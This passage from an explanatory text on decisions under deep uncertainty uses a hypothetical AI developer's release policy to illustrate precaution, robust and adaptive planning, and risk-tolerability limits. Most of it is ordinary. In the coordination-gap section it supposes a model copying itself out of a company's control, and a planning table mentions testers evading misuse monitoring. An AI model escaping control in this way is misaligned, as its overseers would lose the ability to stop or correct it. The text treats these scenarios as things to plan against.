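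The weakness is that somebody has to decide which probabilities go into the set, and the most pessimistic one may determine the choice. If one more assessor joined Larch and put *p* at 60 percent, Larch would hold the model, however many of her colleagues disagreed. Larch's rule for theft, which uses the highest estimate that any assessor can defend, has the same problem. It works only if the other assessors can make her defend her figure.

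Under a stricter test, from *Objective and Subjective Rationality*, it is "objectively rational" to choose one option over another when its expected value is at least as high under every probability in the set. A staged release beats holding at every probability from 1 to 10 percent, so the directors can all reject holding without agreeing on *p*. They can't reject a wide release this way, because it is the best option when *p* is below 2.4 percent.

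### The precautionary principle

Lawmakers and regulators often use a less mathematical rule, the precautionary principle. Governments adopted a weak form of it in the Rio Declaration, at a United Nations conference in 1992. They agreed that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. A stronger form came from a 1998 meeting of around 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists at Wingspread in Wisconsin, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*. The participants wanted precautions against threats to health or the environment even when the causes were not fully established, and said that the proponent of an activity, not the public, should bear the burden of proof.

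Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, reports four versions that the law professor Richard Stewart distinguished. The right-hand column applies them to Larch.

| Version | What it could mean for Larch |
|---|---|
| Doubt does not rule out regulation | A regulator may limit the release before anyone has proved harm |
| Keep a margin of safety | Larch must stay well below the level of access at which tests found harm |
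| Use the best available technology | Larch must install the best safeguards, unless it shows there is no appreciable risk |
| Prohibit | Larch may not release the model at all, unless it shows there is no appreciable risk |

Sunstein accepts the weak form as obviously right, and useful against people who demand proof before acting. He objects to a strong form that requires strict regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. In his view, this form forbids every course of action, including doing nothing, because each one carries some risk.

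One of his examples is arsenic in American drinking water. A proposal to cut the legal limit from 50 to 10 parts per billion would have cost over $200 million a year and saved between about 5 and 112 lives a year. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency feared that this precaution would expose some people to more arsenic, because the cost would close some local water companies and their customers would dig wells containing even more of it. Similarly, banning nuclear power may mean burning more coal, and slow approval of new drugs leaves some patients untreated. Larch would break the strong principle even by holding its model, since holding does harm in the severe future.

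Sunstein argues that so many people find the principle helpful because they see only some of the risks. People dislike losses more than they like equal gains, so they notice the harm a new drug might do more readily than the deaths it might prevent. They also tend to think that nature is safer than it is.

Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, defends the strong form as a shift in the burden of proof that requires firms to research the risks. This answers much of the objection that the principle gives no guidance. If the burden falls on whoever proposes something new, Larch has to produce evidence to release the model but not to withhold it. Larch is also better placed than the public to produce that evidence.

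But the burden of proof would favour existing arrangements even when they are more dangerous. A company proposing a nuclear plant would have to prove that it was safe, while an existing coal plant could keep running without such proof. The historical evidence is also mixed. The arsenic case suggests that strict rules can backfire, but Sunstein also cites a collection of case studies in which governments were too slow to act on real dangers, including asbestos.

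### A narrower principle for catastrophes

Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, proposed replacing the strong form of the precautionary principle with special precautions against the worst outcomes when a catastrophe is possible. He gave three reasons: people sometimes underestimate the expected loss from a catastrophe, politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits much later, and the probabilities may be unknown.

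When the probabilities are unknown, the principle can lead to maximin. The philosopher John Rawls thought maximin made sense when three conditions all hold: the chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares little about gaining more than maximin guarantees, and could hardly accept the worst outcomes of the alternatives. Stephen Gardiner, another philosopher, used these conditions to defend precaution. He imagined a choice between two options. The first will either pay you $100 or get you shot, and the second will either pay you $50 or get you a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds, the second is clearly better.

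One objection Sunstein considers is that this argument is trivial, because anyone would avoid a catastrophe if they had to give up almost nothing to do so. He agrees that real precautions usually require giving up more. Eliminating the worst risks from AI, for example, would also mean losing large gains in health, safety and income. He therefore replaces Rawls's second condition with a rough comparison of how much worse the worst case is and how much people would lose by avoiding it.

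This comparison works well for Larch. Choosing a staged release over a wide one gives up at most 7 points and avoids a loss of 80. Holding the model instead of staging its release would give up 5 or 7 points to avoid a loss of only 5. Larch can make a good case for staging without any probabilities, though it has to know roughly how much worse one outcome is than another.

Economists such as Milton Friedman, following Savage, also object that people's choices always reveal a probability. Sunstein replies that his two Labradors make choices about cars and strangers, but nobody would conclude from those choices that the dogs are never uncertain. He concedes that regulators can usually find at least a range of probabilities, but says the exceptions matter.

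A harder problem is deciding which catastrophes to consider. Gardiner would consider only credible threats, but dismissing a threat as not credible is already a judgement about its probability. Two directors who put the probability of a catastrophe at 1 in 10 and 1 in 10,000 may also disagree about whether it is credible.

Sunstein concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable when the probability of a real catastrophe is unknown and waiting for more information would be unwise. If society takes too many precautions as a result, he writes, "well, so be it". This conclusion is hard to reconcile with his argument about arsenic, because unnecessary precautions can also cause deaths.

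### The value of keeping options open

Larch may not have to make its whole decision today. A reversible action has an extra benefit, called option value, if Larch expects to learn something before it has to commit. Sunstein compares such a precaution to buying an option, paying now to be able to prevent an irreversible harm later.

Suppose that *p* is 2 percent, so a wide release has the highest expected value, 5.84 points. Larch could instead run a three-month trial with a few customers. The trial costs 1 point and reveals which future is coming before any serious harm occurs. Larch would then release the model widely in the benign future, release it in stages in the troubled one, and hold it in the severe one:

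0.49 × 14 + 0.49 × 5 + 0.02 × (−15) − 1 = 8.01.

The trial is worth about 2.2 points more than an immediate wide release. Reversibility is valuable only when new information can still change what someone does, so the trial would waste a point if Larch learned nothing from it. It would also be useless if Larch published the model's weights on the first day, since other people would keep their copies whatever the trial showed.

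Waiting can also do harm. American government guidance from 2003, which Sunstein quotes, told agencies to consider deferring a decision when they lacked data, but warned that delay and further research would both have costs. In a pandemic, many people may die while a government waits for better data.

Option value also doesn't cover everything people mean by an irreversible loss. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, Sunstein (2008) points out that every loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs only one way. He distinguishes the economist's concern with flexibility from the view in environmental ethics that some harms are different in kind. On that view, the extinction of a species would be a special loss even if nobody expected to learn more about it.

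Larch's trial might also fail to warn of the severe future, because criminals could wait for the wide release before using the model. If the trial never detected that future, and made it look benign half the time and troubled the other half, its expected value would still be about 7.1 points, because most of its value comes from telling a benign future from a troubled one. The high expected value therefore doesn't show that the trial would detect any signs of an attack, and a director who is mainly worried about the severe future should ask which signs it could detect.

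## How do robust and adaptive planning work?

Larch's trial will help only if somebody decides beforehand which signs to look for and what to do when one appears. Several planning methods help people make those decisions. Most come from RAND or from Dutch water engineers, who had to plan armies and flood defences decades ahead using forecasts they did not trust.

An argument at RAND in 1982 shows the difficulty. Its analysts had built detailed computer models of war to help the US military choose weapons and strategy. That April, Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands and Britain sent a fleet to retake them. Everyone knew which forces would fight, and the fleet needed weeks to arrive, so sceptics challenged the modellers to predict the war. The modellers declined, saying their models were for insight, not prediction. The sceptics wondered what such insight was worth if nobody could trust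 the models' predictions.

A model can help people test a plan even if it cannot predict what will happen. In the usual "predict-then-act" approach, people first agree on how likely each future is and then pick the best action. An "agree-on-decisions" approach starts with a proposed plan. Analysts look for futures in which it would fail, and the people involved change it until they can all accept it, perhaps for different reasons. In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, Lempert (2025) argues that under deep uncertainty, methods based on prediction can undermine trust and hinder good decisions. For example, people who dislike a plan can attack the forecast behind it without discussing the plan itself.

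### Assumption-Based Planning

The simplest of these methods needs no computer. Dewar, Builder and colleagues developed it to test plans for the US Army and described it in *Assumption-Based Planning* (1993). The army had based its long-range plans on current trends, which became a poor guide when the Cold War ended.

Planners start with an existing plan and list its assumptions, including unwritten ones. An assumption is important if the organisation would have to change the plan significantly should it prove false. The planners then look for plausible events that could make an important assumption false during the life of the plan. In a 2002 book, also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar uses "load-bearing" for the important assumptions and "vulnerable" for those that such events could make false.

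For each of these assumptions, the planners choose a signpost, an event or threshold that shows whether the assumption is becoming more likely to fail. They also choose two types of action. A *shaping action* tries to control whether the assumption fails, and a *hedging action* prepares the organisation in case it does. Larch's plan for a staged release might give this table:

| Assumption | Signpost | Shaping action | Hedging action |
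|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring will catch most misuse | Hired testers evade it more than one time in five | Improve the monitoring before adding customers | Build a way to cut off any customer within an hour |
| Nobody will publish the weights of an equally capable model this year | A published model comes close to Larch's on tests of dangerous skills | Share safety findings with its developer | Help hospitals and power companies to strengthen their defences now |

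Dewar and colleagues recommend that planners find hedging actions by inventing a believable world in which the assumption has already failed and planning for that world. This avoids a common problem in meetings, where people who think a failure is unlikely see no reason to discuss it. But the method does not show planners which assumptions they have overlooked, and Dewar and colleagues admit that the result will be only as good as the planners' insight and care.

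### Robust Decision Making, step by step

Robust Decision Making (RDM) uses a computer to search for failures that planners might not imagine. Participants first sort what they know under four letters: X for the uncertainties outside their control, L for the levers they can pull, R for the relationships that connect actions to results, and M for the measures of success. The relationships are usually expressed as a computer model.

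Analysts then run each strategy through many futures, each of which is one complete set of values for the uncertainties. If Larch has ten uncertainties and tries only three values for each, there are 59,049 combinations, so analysts usually run a varied sample of them.

The next step, scenario discovery, looks for what the futures in which a plan fails have in common. Suppose Larch tests its staged release in 10,000 futures and it fails to meet the company's safety goal in 1,200 of them. One widely used algorithm starts with all 10,000 and repeatedly removes a small group with the highest or lowest values of one uncertainty. Each time, it chooses the group whose removal leaves the highest share of failures among the remaining futures. It might end with the futures in which monitoring catches less than 30 percent of misuse and a rival publishes a similar model within six months. If the plan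 fails in 900 of 1,500 such futures, they account for 75 percent of all failures and have a failure rate of 60 percent, compared with 12 percent overall. The directors can describe this scenario in a sentence, and it is harder to dismiss as one person's worry because it comes from a test of their own plan.

The analysts then compare the strategies' strengths and weaknesses. A robust strategy does acceptably well across many plausible futures, compared with the alternatives. One way to measure this is to set a limit on regret and see how widely each strategy stays within it. Take Larch's earlier expected values, with *p* as the probability of the severe future, and suppose the directors will accept being up to 3 points below the best option.

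| Strategy | Within 3 points of the best when *p* is |
|---|---|
| Wide release | 0 to 6 percent |
| Staged release | 0 to 82 percent |
| Hold | 27 to 100 percent |

A staged release is acceptable over the widest range, so directors with very different views could support it. Unlike minimax regret, this test does not depend solely on the worst case.

Finally, the group revises the strategies and tests them again. In a study of the Colorado River for the US Bureau of Reclamation, analysts found the best package of water projects for each of many futures. Projects that appeared in most packages could go ahead early, and the others could wait until it became clearer which future was coming.

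### A carbon tax, with or without subsidies

In a 2000 study, David Robalino and Robert Lempert used an early version of RDM to ask whether governments should subsidise low-carbon technology as well as taxing carbon. They compared four strategies: a tax, a subsidy, both and neither. The tax would rise every year but return to its starting level in a recession. The subsidy would end once the technology had won a large enough market share or clearly failed to.

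Robalino and Lempert's model simulated producers choosing between energy technologies and learning from one another's experience. They kept only combinations of its 30 uncertain inputs that reproduced the economic history of 1950 to 2000, and searched for combinations that were as different from one another as possible. This gave them 1,611 futures. Although all of these fitted the same past, their emissions in the middle of the twenty-first century differed by up to a factor of ten.

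A tax, with or without a subsidy, consistently did better than a subsidy alone or no action. The tax alone did best when new technologies could spread easily and climate change did little damage, and combining it with a subsidy did best otherwise. When each was the wrong choice, the combination had fairly small regret and the tax alone had large regret. A government could therefore favour the combination without knowing which future it faced.

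The main comparison covered only six of the model's 30 uncertainties. To check their conclusion, Robalino and Lempert had a computer search the others for a plausible future that would overturn it. The search found none. It was a much harder test than a few hand-picked scenarios, but it could only find futures that the model could represent. They had also assumed that no technology would spread faster than the fastest on record, and a similar limit would be hard to justify in a study of AI.

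A later study for four neighbouring cities in North Carolina, including Raleigh and Durham, also dealt with day-to-day decisions. It helped the cities' water managers move from fixed rules for shortages to triggers based on the risk of running out. A fixed rule might restrict garden watering whenever a reservoir is half empty, but a risk-based trigger can take into account that a half-empty reservoir is more worrying at the start of a dry summer than just before the winter rains. The study also helped the cities replace fixed construction plans with adaptive ones and coordinate despite their different goals.

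### Adaptive pathways and tipping points

Dutch officials used to plan their water defences around official climate scenarios. When a new set of scenarios came out in 2006, they had to revise regulations and update every strategic plan based on the old set. The government wanted a method that depended less on any particular forecast. Researchers responded by first working out how much change each measure could withstand before it stopped meeting its objective, a limit they called an adaptation tipping point. They needed scenarios only to estimate when conditions would reach that limit.

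Suppose a dike can cope with one metre of sea-level rise, and its replacement would take 30 years to plan and build.

| Rise per year | Dike reaches its limit | Latest start on replacement | Rise by that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 mm | Year 200 | Year 170 | 85 cm |
| 10 mm | Year 100 | Year 70 | 70 cm |
| 20 mm | Year 50 | Year 20 | 40 cm |

The tipping point is one metre in every row, but the time to act varies by 150 years. A rule of "start when the sea has risen 70 centimetres" would work in the first two cases and be 15 years late in the third. The signpost has to reflect the speed of change and the time needed to respond, as well as the present level.

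*Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) combines tipping points with the signposts and hedging actions of adaptive planning. Planners draw the possible sequences of measures like a metro map. Each measure is a line that ends at its tipping point, and planners can change to another line before they reach it. The map also shows which early choices would rule out later ones. For example, a city that lets people build houses beside its dike may be unable to widen the dike later. Planners therefore choose what to do now, protect the options they may need later, and decide which signals should prompt a switch.

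Haasnoot and colleagues tried the method on long-term water management in the Rhine Delta and concluded that it was worth testing and using further. The Dutch Delta Programme, the national plan for flood safety and fresh water, adopted the method and helped develop it. STOWA, a Dutch water research foundation, says the programme links short-term decisions with options for adapting later. In 2010 the head of the programme said its aims included "keeping options open and avoiding 'lock-in'".

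A signal should arrive in time and raise few false alarms. Later work by Haasnoot and colleagues found that the outcome people care about, such as flood damage, can be a poor signal. Severe floods are so rare that the damage record may show no trend until it is too late. A less dramatic measure, such as the average flow of a river, may give better warning. AI developers have the same problem if they wait for serious attacks to show whether their safeguards work.

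### Info-gap theory

Yakov Ben-Haim, an Israeli engineer, developed another approach, called info-gap theory. It starts with a best estimate and asks how wrong the estimate could be before a decision gives an unacceptable result. Let *q* be an option, *u* the uncertain quantity and R(q, u) the result. U(α) is the set of all values within a distance α of the estimate, and *r* is the lowest acceptable result. The robustness of *q* is

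α̂(q) = max { α : min_{u ∈ U(α)} R(q, u) ≥ r }.

Suppose Larch's best estimate of *p* is 2 percent and the directors want an expected value of at least 3 points. A wide release meets this goal until *p* reaches 4.6 percent, so its robustness is 2.6 percentage points. A staged release meets it until *p* reaches 11.5 percent, so its robustness is 9.5 percentage points. Larch would therefore release in stages, even though a wide release has the higher expected value if the estimate is right. If the directors demanded 5.6 points, however, the staged release would fall short even if the estimate were right, and they would choose the wide one. The method shows how a more ambitious goal leaves less room for error in the estimate.

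The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich objects that info-gap theory searches outwards from a single estimate, which may be very poor under severe uncertainty, and stops at the first failure. Suppose Larch expects criminals to spread their misuse across about 50 accounts, but admits that the number could be anything from 1 to 1,000. Monitor A misses groups of 20 to 30 accounts, because they look like school classes, and catches groups of every other size. Monitor B catches only groups of 10 to 90. Counting from the estimate of 50, A first fails 20 accounts away, while B works up to 40 accounts away. Info-gap theory therefore ranks B above A, although A catches 989 of the 1,000 possible sizes and B catches 81. Sniedovich also argues that the method is a version of maximin, applied to the area around the estimate.

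Ben-Haim replies that the method does not assume the estimate is good and rules out no value in advance, because α has no upper limit. He also says that maximin requires people to know the worst case, whereas his method is for people who don't know how bad things could get. This difference affects how someone would use the two rules, but it does not answer the example of the monitors, because the calculation for A ends at 30 accounts whatever the limit on α. Preferring B makes sense only if the true number is probably close to 50, which is a judgement about likelihood. The objection matters less when results only get worse in one direction, as they do when *p* rises. In other cases, it is safer to check the whole plausible range as well.

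### Do probabilities come back in?

RDM does not depend on one estimate, but someone still has to choose which futures to test, and that choice can bring in a hidden assumption about how likely each future is. In Larch's case, if analysts test values of *p* spaced evenly from 0 to 10 percent, wide release has the highest expected value in 24 percent of the futures. If they instead space the values evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.01 to 10 percent, so that each tenfold range contains the same number, wide release does best in about 80 percent. Anyone who counted futures would therefore reach the opposite conclusion, even though the staff's views had not changed.

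Analysts can avoid much of this problem by reporting where the best choice changes instead of how often each option is best. Wide release stops being best at about 2.4 percent, no matter how they space the values. RDM studies often present results this way, and some test each strategy against a set of probability distributions.

The results still depend on the range of futures tested. If the analysts had stopped at *p* = 1 percent, they would have missed the change at 2.4 percent. The objection is partly right, because leaving out a future is a judgement about likelihood, as with Gardiner's credible threats. A sensible precaution is to let critics of the plan add their own futures.

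### What evaluations have found

There is much more evidence that people can use these methods than that the methods improve results. Dewar and colleagues wrote that no short-term test could prove that a planning method works, and that following one plan over time would not prove it either, unless a rival plan ran alongside it. They therefore asked whether planners found the method useful. By that test it had succeeded in parts of the US Army, but planners may like a method for reasons unrelated to its results.

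Researchers have tested RDM's displays and procedures in a few laboratory and field experiments, but its developers say it needs much more evaluation. They credit it with helping competing users of Colorado River water agree on which dangers they faced. This is encouraging because RDM is meant to help people who disagree, but it is the developers' own account.

One known weakness of these methods is that different definitions of robustness can rank the same strategies differently. A group could choose the definition that favours its preferred plan, so it should choose before it sees the results. It is also not yet clear when two groups that frame a problem differently will reach the same answer. Building a suitable model is too expensive for many organisations, and they may do better to list their assumptions and spend an afternoon debating them.

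### A release policy as an adaptive plan

For Larch's release policy, the four parts of the RDM frame might look like this:

| Part | Entries |
|---|---|
| Uncertainties (X) | Number and skill of attackers; how far tests underestimate the model; when rivals publish similar models; how fast other organisations improve their defences |
| Levers (L) | Number and type of customers; strength of safeguards; amount of monitoring; time between stages; withdrawal of access |
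| Relationships (R) | How access and safeguards affect the number of attacks and their success; how attacks cause damage; how customers benefit |
| Measures (M) | Deaths and financial losses; benefits to users; revenue; time needed to reverse a mistake |

The third row is the hardest to fill in because nobody has a tested model of how criminals respond to a safeguard, whereas engineers know roughly how water flows through a reservoir. Larch could begin by running Murray and colleagues' formula for cyberattack damage under several assumptions about how attackers adapt. If the preferred policy changed with the assumption, the directors would know which research to fund first.

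The if-then commitments in developers' safety frameworks are a simple form of adaptive planning. The capability threshold is the signpost, and the required safeguards are the action prepared in advance. As with the dike, the signpost has to allow time to respond. If Larch learns that it needs stronger security only on the day a model is ready, and that security takes nine months to build, it must either delay the release or go ahead without the security. A lower warning level, which a less capable model would cross first, would avoid that choice.

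Public bodies could make similar commitments. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, proposes that certain capabilities or patterns of incidents should automatically trigger tighter access, independent review or suspension. Xavier adds that the rules should remain usable whether AI progress slows, continues at its current rate or accelerates, and that officials should review them every three or six months. Xavier says nobody has yet tested this framework in practice.

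### When prevention fails

In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) argues that developers plan mainly for preventing harm and too little for responding to it. He credits them with clear internal triggers, named decision-makers and promises to withhold a model that lacks the required safeguards. But each trigger covers only one company and one type of hazard. The policies contain no explicit response to a cyberattack that disables safety systems in a biology laboratory, or to a model that copies itself out of a company's control but cannot then improve itself. In such a crisis, companies, cloud providers and governments might have to discuss who does what for the first time, or act without knowing what the others will decide.

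He attributes this gap to incentives. A company that slows down or keeps an emergency team ready pays the whole cost, while everyone shares the benefit. Vague plans also give managers more freedom when they negotiate with regulators and competitors.

Mengesha's remedy is a Scenario Response Registry. An independent panel would choose a set of possible crises, and a public authority would collect each organisation's plan for them. The plans would state what would trigger action, what the organisation would do and what resources it had set aside. The authority would look for gaps and conflicts, and run exercises. For example, Larch might plan to rely on its cloud provider to shut down stolen copies of a model, while the provider planned to wait for a court order. The two could discover this conflict in an exercise, before a theft happened.

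Companies that filed good plans might get easier access to government contracts or public computing power. They might also post a bond and lose it if they failed to act when a trigger they had set was met. Some plans would remain confidential because publishing them could help attackers.

The comparison with other fields is persuasive up to a point. International health rules require countries to report certain disease outbreaks, and nuclear operators share a scale for describing accidents. Mengesha notes that AI incidents are harder to classify and that countries often fall short of the health rules. He also cites experiments in which players needed to cooperate to avoid a disaster, but stopped when they did not know where the danger began. These experiments support only part of his case, because a registry would reduce doubt about what others will do but would not show where the danger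 begins.

He recognises that organisations might file impressive plans they could not carry out, or influence the choice of scenarios to suit themselves. A small voluntary version would still test the idea, and would need only some scenarios, a few organisations, a reviewer and regular exercises.

### Exploratory modelling for AI

Interest in using these methods for AI is growing. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) recommends that governments choose emergency capabilities that are valuable in many futures or give cheap protection against the worst ones, and names RDM as a way to choose them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends preparing for a range of futures and calls for independent tests of the models of AI progress that influence investment.

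A more ambitious proposal, also from 2026, is to build an open-source model that would generate tens of thousands of futures for AI policy. Research institutes could adapt it, find the groups of futures in which their proposals fail, and prepare alternatives. One set of futures might begin with a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, where many advanced chips are made, and branch depending on whether the factories survive and whether other countries have stockpiled chips. Even a few such questions produce more combinations than people could write out as stories.

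The proposal's author had seen many forecasts and hand-written scenarios about AI, but no exploratory modelling of this type. Nobody appears to have published a full RDM study of a frontier developer's release policy. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026), which addresses a related question, used generative AI for a large-scale analysis that would otherwise have been too expensive. Generative AI could make exploratory work much cheaper, but the simulated experts in the cyberattack study often gave narrower ranges than human experts did. Analysts who let a language model choose the futures should therefore check that it has not left out the extreme ones.

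Secrecy may be a bigger obstacle than cost. If companies and governments hide their most important advances, planners may not see a signpost until it is already time to act, so they would have to prepare for more futures in advance. Research institutes that now make different mistakes could also all overlook the same danger if they tested their plans on the same software model.

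## How much risk is acceptable, and who decides?

A robust plan meets its goals in many possible futures, but someone has to choose the goals. Larch's directors set the limit on the chance of the model being stolen at 1 percent a year. They could as easily have chosen 0.1 percent or 5 percent, and most of the people a stolen model might harm had no say.

### Four ways to set a limit

The American engineer Chauncey Starr suggested in 1969 that people's behaviour shows how much risk they accept, an approach called revealed preference. He reasoned that a society that has lived with a technology for a long time has probably reached an acceptable balance between risk and benefit. Starr compared accident records with estimates of benefit and concluded that people accept roughly 1,000 times more risk from voluntary activities, such as skiing, than from involuntary ones with similar benefits. Dutch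 engineers later used the same reasoning for flood defences. TU Delft's *Safety Standards* sets out their scheme, in which the acceptable yearly chance of death is 1 in 100 for a mountain climber, 1 in 10,000 for a driver, and 1 in a million for someone living near a factory that brings them no benefit.

The main objection is that behaviour shows consent only when people know the risk and have an alternative. A family may live beside a chemical plant because it cannot afford to live anywhere else. For a new technology, there is also no record of how people have behaved towards it.

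In a 1978 study, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and their colleagues asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, to judge the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies. Asking people directly in this way is called the expressed preference approach. The participants thought most of the existing risks were too high, which undermines Starr's assumption that people had accepted them. But survey answers can change with the wording of the questions, and people can ask for more safety in a survey without giving anything up to get it.

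Cost-benefit analysis puts a monetary value on reducing risk. In *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), valued preventing one death at about £1 million. The figure reflects what people would pay for a small reduction in risk, not the price of a particular person's life. An average person would pay about £10 to reduce their own chance of death by 1 in 100,000, so 100,000 such people would together pay £1 million to prevent one expected death. Because the method compares only total costs and benefits, a project could pass the test while exposing a few people to great danger. HSE objects that the method on its own sets no upper limit on anyone's risk.

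Most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries, according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024). Many use the same limit for individuals, a 1-in-a-million chance of death a year. They agree much less about large accidents. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the frequency they accept ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year, so a regulator could find precedents for very different limits.

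Copying a limit also assumes that the benefits are comparable. Maritime regulators took their ratio of risk to benefit from aviation and used company revenue to measure the benefit. Koessler and colleagues point out that revenue would be a poor measure for AI, because it may not reflect benefits such as fundamental scientific advances.

### The British tolerability framework

HSE combines several of these approaches. It first published its framework in 1988 for nuclear power stations, after a public inquiry led by Sir Frank Layfield, and later extended it to other industries. For the risk of death, the framework has three regions:

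| Region | One person's chance of death per year | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | The activity must become safer or stop, except in exceptional cases |
| Tolerable | Between that limit and 1 in a million | The activity may continue if the risk is as low as reasonably practicable |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | The regulator does not usually ask for more |

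HSE calls a risk "tolerable" if society will live with it to secure certain benefits, even if not everyone is happy with it, provided that someone is controlling it properly. The figures are guidelines, and the upper limits rarely make a difference. In 1999–2000, for example, about 1 in 21,000 British construction workers died in accidents at work, far below the limit of 1 in 1,000.

Most of the pressure to improve therefore comes from the rule that risk in the middle region must be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Its meaning comes from a 1949 court case, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*. An employer must compare the risk with the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may refuse a safety measure only if these are grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

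Suppose 200 people live near a factory that gives each of them a 1-in-10,000 chance of death a year. A new barrier would reduce this to 1 in 100,000 for 20 years. It would prevent 200 × 20 × 0.00009 = 0.36 expected deaths, worth £360,000 at HSE's 2001 value. If the barrier cost £1 million, it would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but under ALARP the factory would probably have to build it, because the cost is only 2.8 times the benefit. At £5 million, the ratio would be about 14 and the factory could probably refuse. The law sets no exact ratio, although HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covered major chemical hazards and has since been withdrawn, mentions a suggested maximum of 10. A company cannot refuse simply because it is short of money.

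Critics call the rule vague, and it is also hard to apply under deep uncertainty. Larch's assessors still disagree about the chance of theft, so one could find the cost of a safeguard grossly disproportionate while the other finds it well worth paying. HSE avoids many such arguments by expecting companies to follow established good practice regardless of the estimated risk. This is a sensible starting point, but a young industry has little good practice to follow, and its companies may write most of it themselves.

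### Limits on large accidents

A limit on each person's risk does not limit the total number of deaths. TU Delft gives the example of a car with a 1-in-100,000 chance each year of causing a death through a technical failure. If 1,000 people own one, there will be about one death in a century. If ten million people own one, there will be about 100 a year, although no owner is in more danger than before.

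Regulators therefore also look at how many people one accident could kill. An F-N curve shows the yearly frequency, *F*, of accidents that kill *N* or more people. It is a version of Kaplan and Garrick's risk curve, with deaths as the damage. A regulator can set a limit line that the curve must stay below:

F(N) ≤ C / N^α.

*C* sets the height of the line, and α sets how quickly the permitted frequency falls as accidents get larger. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the line is straight with a slope of −α.

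HSE specifies one point on such a line. It considers an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure came from a political decision about the chemical plants at Canvey Island, on the Thames. Parliament discussed the plants' risks, and ministers judged the risks just tolerable after improvements. A line through this point has *C* = 50/5,000 = 0.01 if the slope is −1, and *C* = 50²/5,000 = 0.5 if the slope is −2. The last column shows the Dutch limit for industrial sites, which has a slope of −2 and *C* = 0.001.

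| Deaths in one accident | HSE's point, slope −1 | HSE's point, slope −2 | Dutch limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 1,000 a year | 1 in 200 a year | 1 in 100,000 a year |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2 million | 1 in a billion |
| 100,000 or more | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 20 billion | 1 in 10 trillion |

The steeper line through HSE's point is 2,000 times stricter for the largest accidents but five times more lenient for the smallest. HSE meant its criterion for industrial sites, so the bottom row is far outside the criterion's intended use.

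Engineers call a slope of −1 risk neutral, because an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer. A hazard that followed this line at every size would have the extreme fat tail described earlier, in which each tenfold step adds the same number of expected deaths. With a slope of −2, each step adds only a tenth as many as the last. People usually justify the steeper slope by arguing that the public dislikes 1,000 deaths in one explosion more than 1,000 deaths in separate car crashes. HSE's withdrawn guidance used −1 and noted that research had questioned giving large accidents extra weight. Extra weight is easier to justify for an event so large that it would destroy the hospitals, governments and trade that people need to recover from it.

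Limit lines can also give inconsistent answers, as Evans and Verlander argued in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* (1997). Evans and Høj repeat the argument in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander* (2023), with an example in which the limit is *F* = 1/*N*. One plant has an accident that kills 10 people once in 10 years, and another has one that kills 100 people once in 100 years, so each is exactly at its limit. If a regulator treats them as one system and adds their limits together, the combined limit is 2/*N*. Accidents that kill 10 or more people happen 0.11 times a year across the two plants, against a permitted 0.2, so the combined system is at only 55 percent of its limit, even though neither plant has changed.

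This happens because the test depends only on the point where the curve comes closest to the line. Each of these plants causes one death a year on average. A plant whose curve followed the line from 1 to 1,000 deaths would cause about 7.5 deaths a year, and would also count as just tolerable. Evans and Verlander prefer to minimise expected harm, which can be calculated with extra weight on large accidents. Their objection to limit lines is sound, but their alternative needs the full probability distribution, which is hardest to estimate in the tail.

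### Nuclear safety goals

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted two safety goals in 1986. Both compare the danger from a nuclear plant with dangers people already face:

- The risk that a reactor accident soon kills an average person living near the plant should be no more than 0.1 percent of that person's risk of death from all other accidents.
- The risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1 percent of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

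If about 1 in 2,000 Americans die in accidents each year, the first goal allows a risk of about 1 in 2 million a year. The commission's staff also use simpler targets that engineers can check with probabilistic risk assessment, such as core damage no more than once in 10,000 reactor-years. By the counts given earlier, the world's reactors have had core-melt accidents somewhat more often than this.

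The commission uses these goals to judge whether it needs new rules for all plants, rather than to test each reactor. Inspectors then check whether each plant follows the rules, so an operator can comply by fitting the required equipment, without having to prove that the remaining risk is below 1 in 2 million.

### Why a company's risk appetite is not enough

A company's risk appetite is how much risk it will accept in pursuit of its own objectives. This is a reasonable basis for decisions when its owners bear the losses. Suppose Larch is worth $10 billion, expects to earn $200 million from a release, and believes there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the release will cause $1 trillion of damage to other people. The expected damage is $1 billion, five times the earnings. But Larch's shareholders cannot lose more than the company is worth, so their expected loss is at most $10 million. Even if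 Larch estimates every number honestly, the release is worthwhile for its shareholders despite the much larger expected harm to everyone else.

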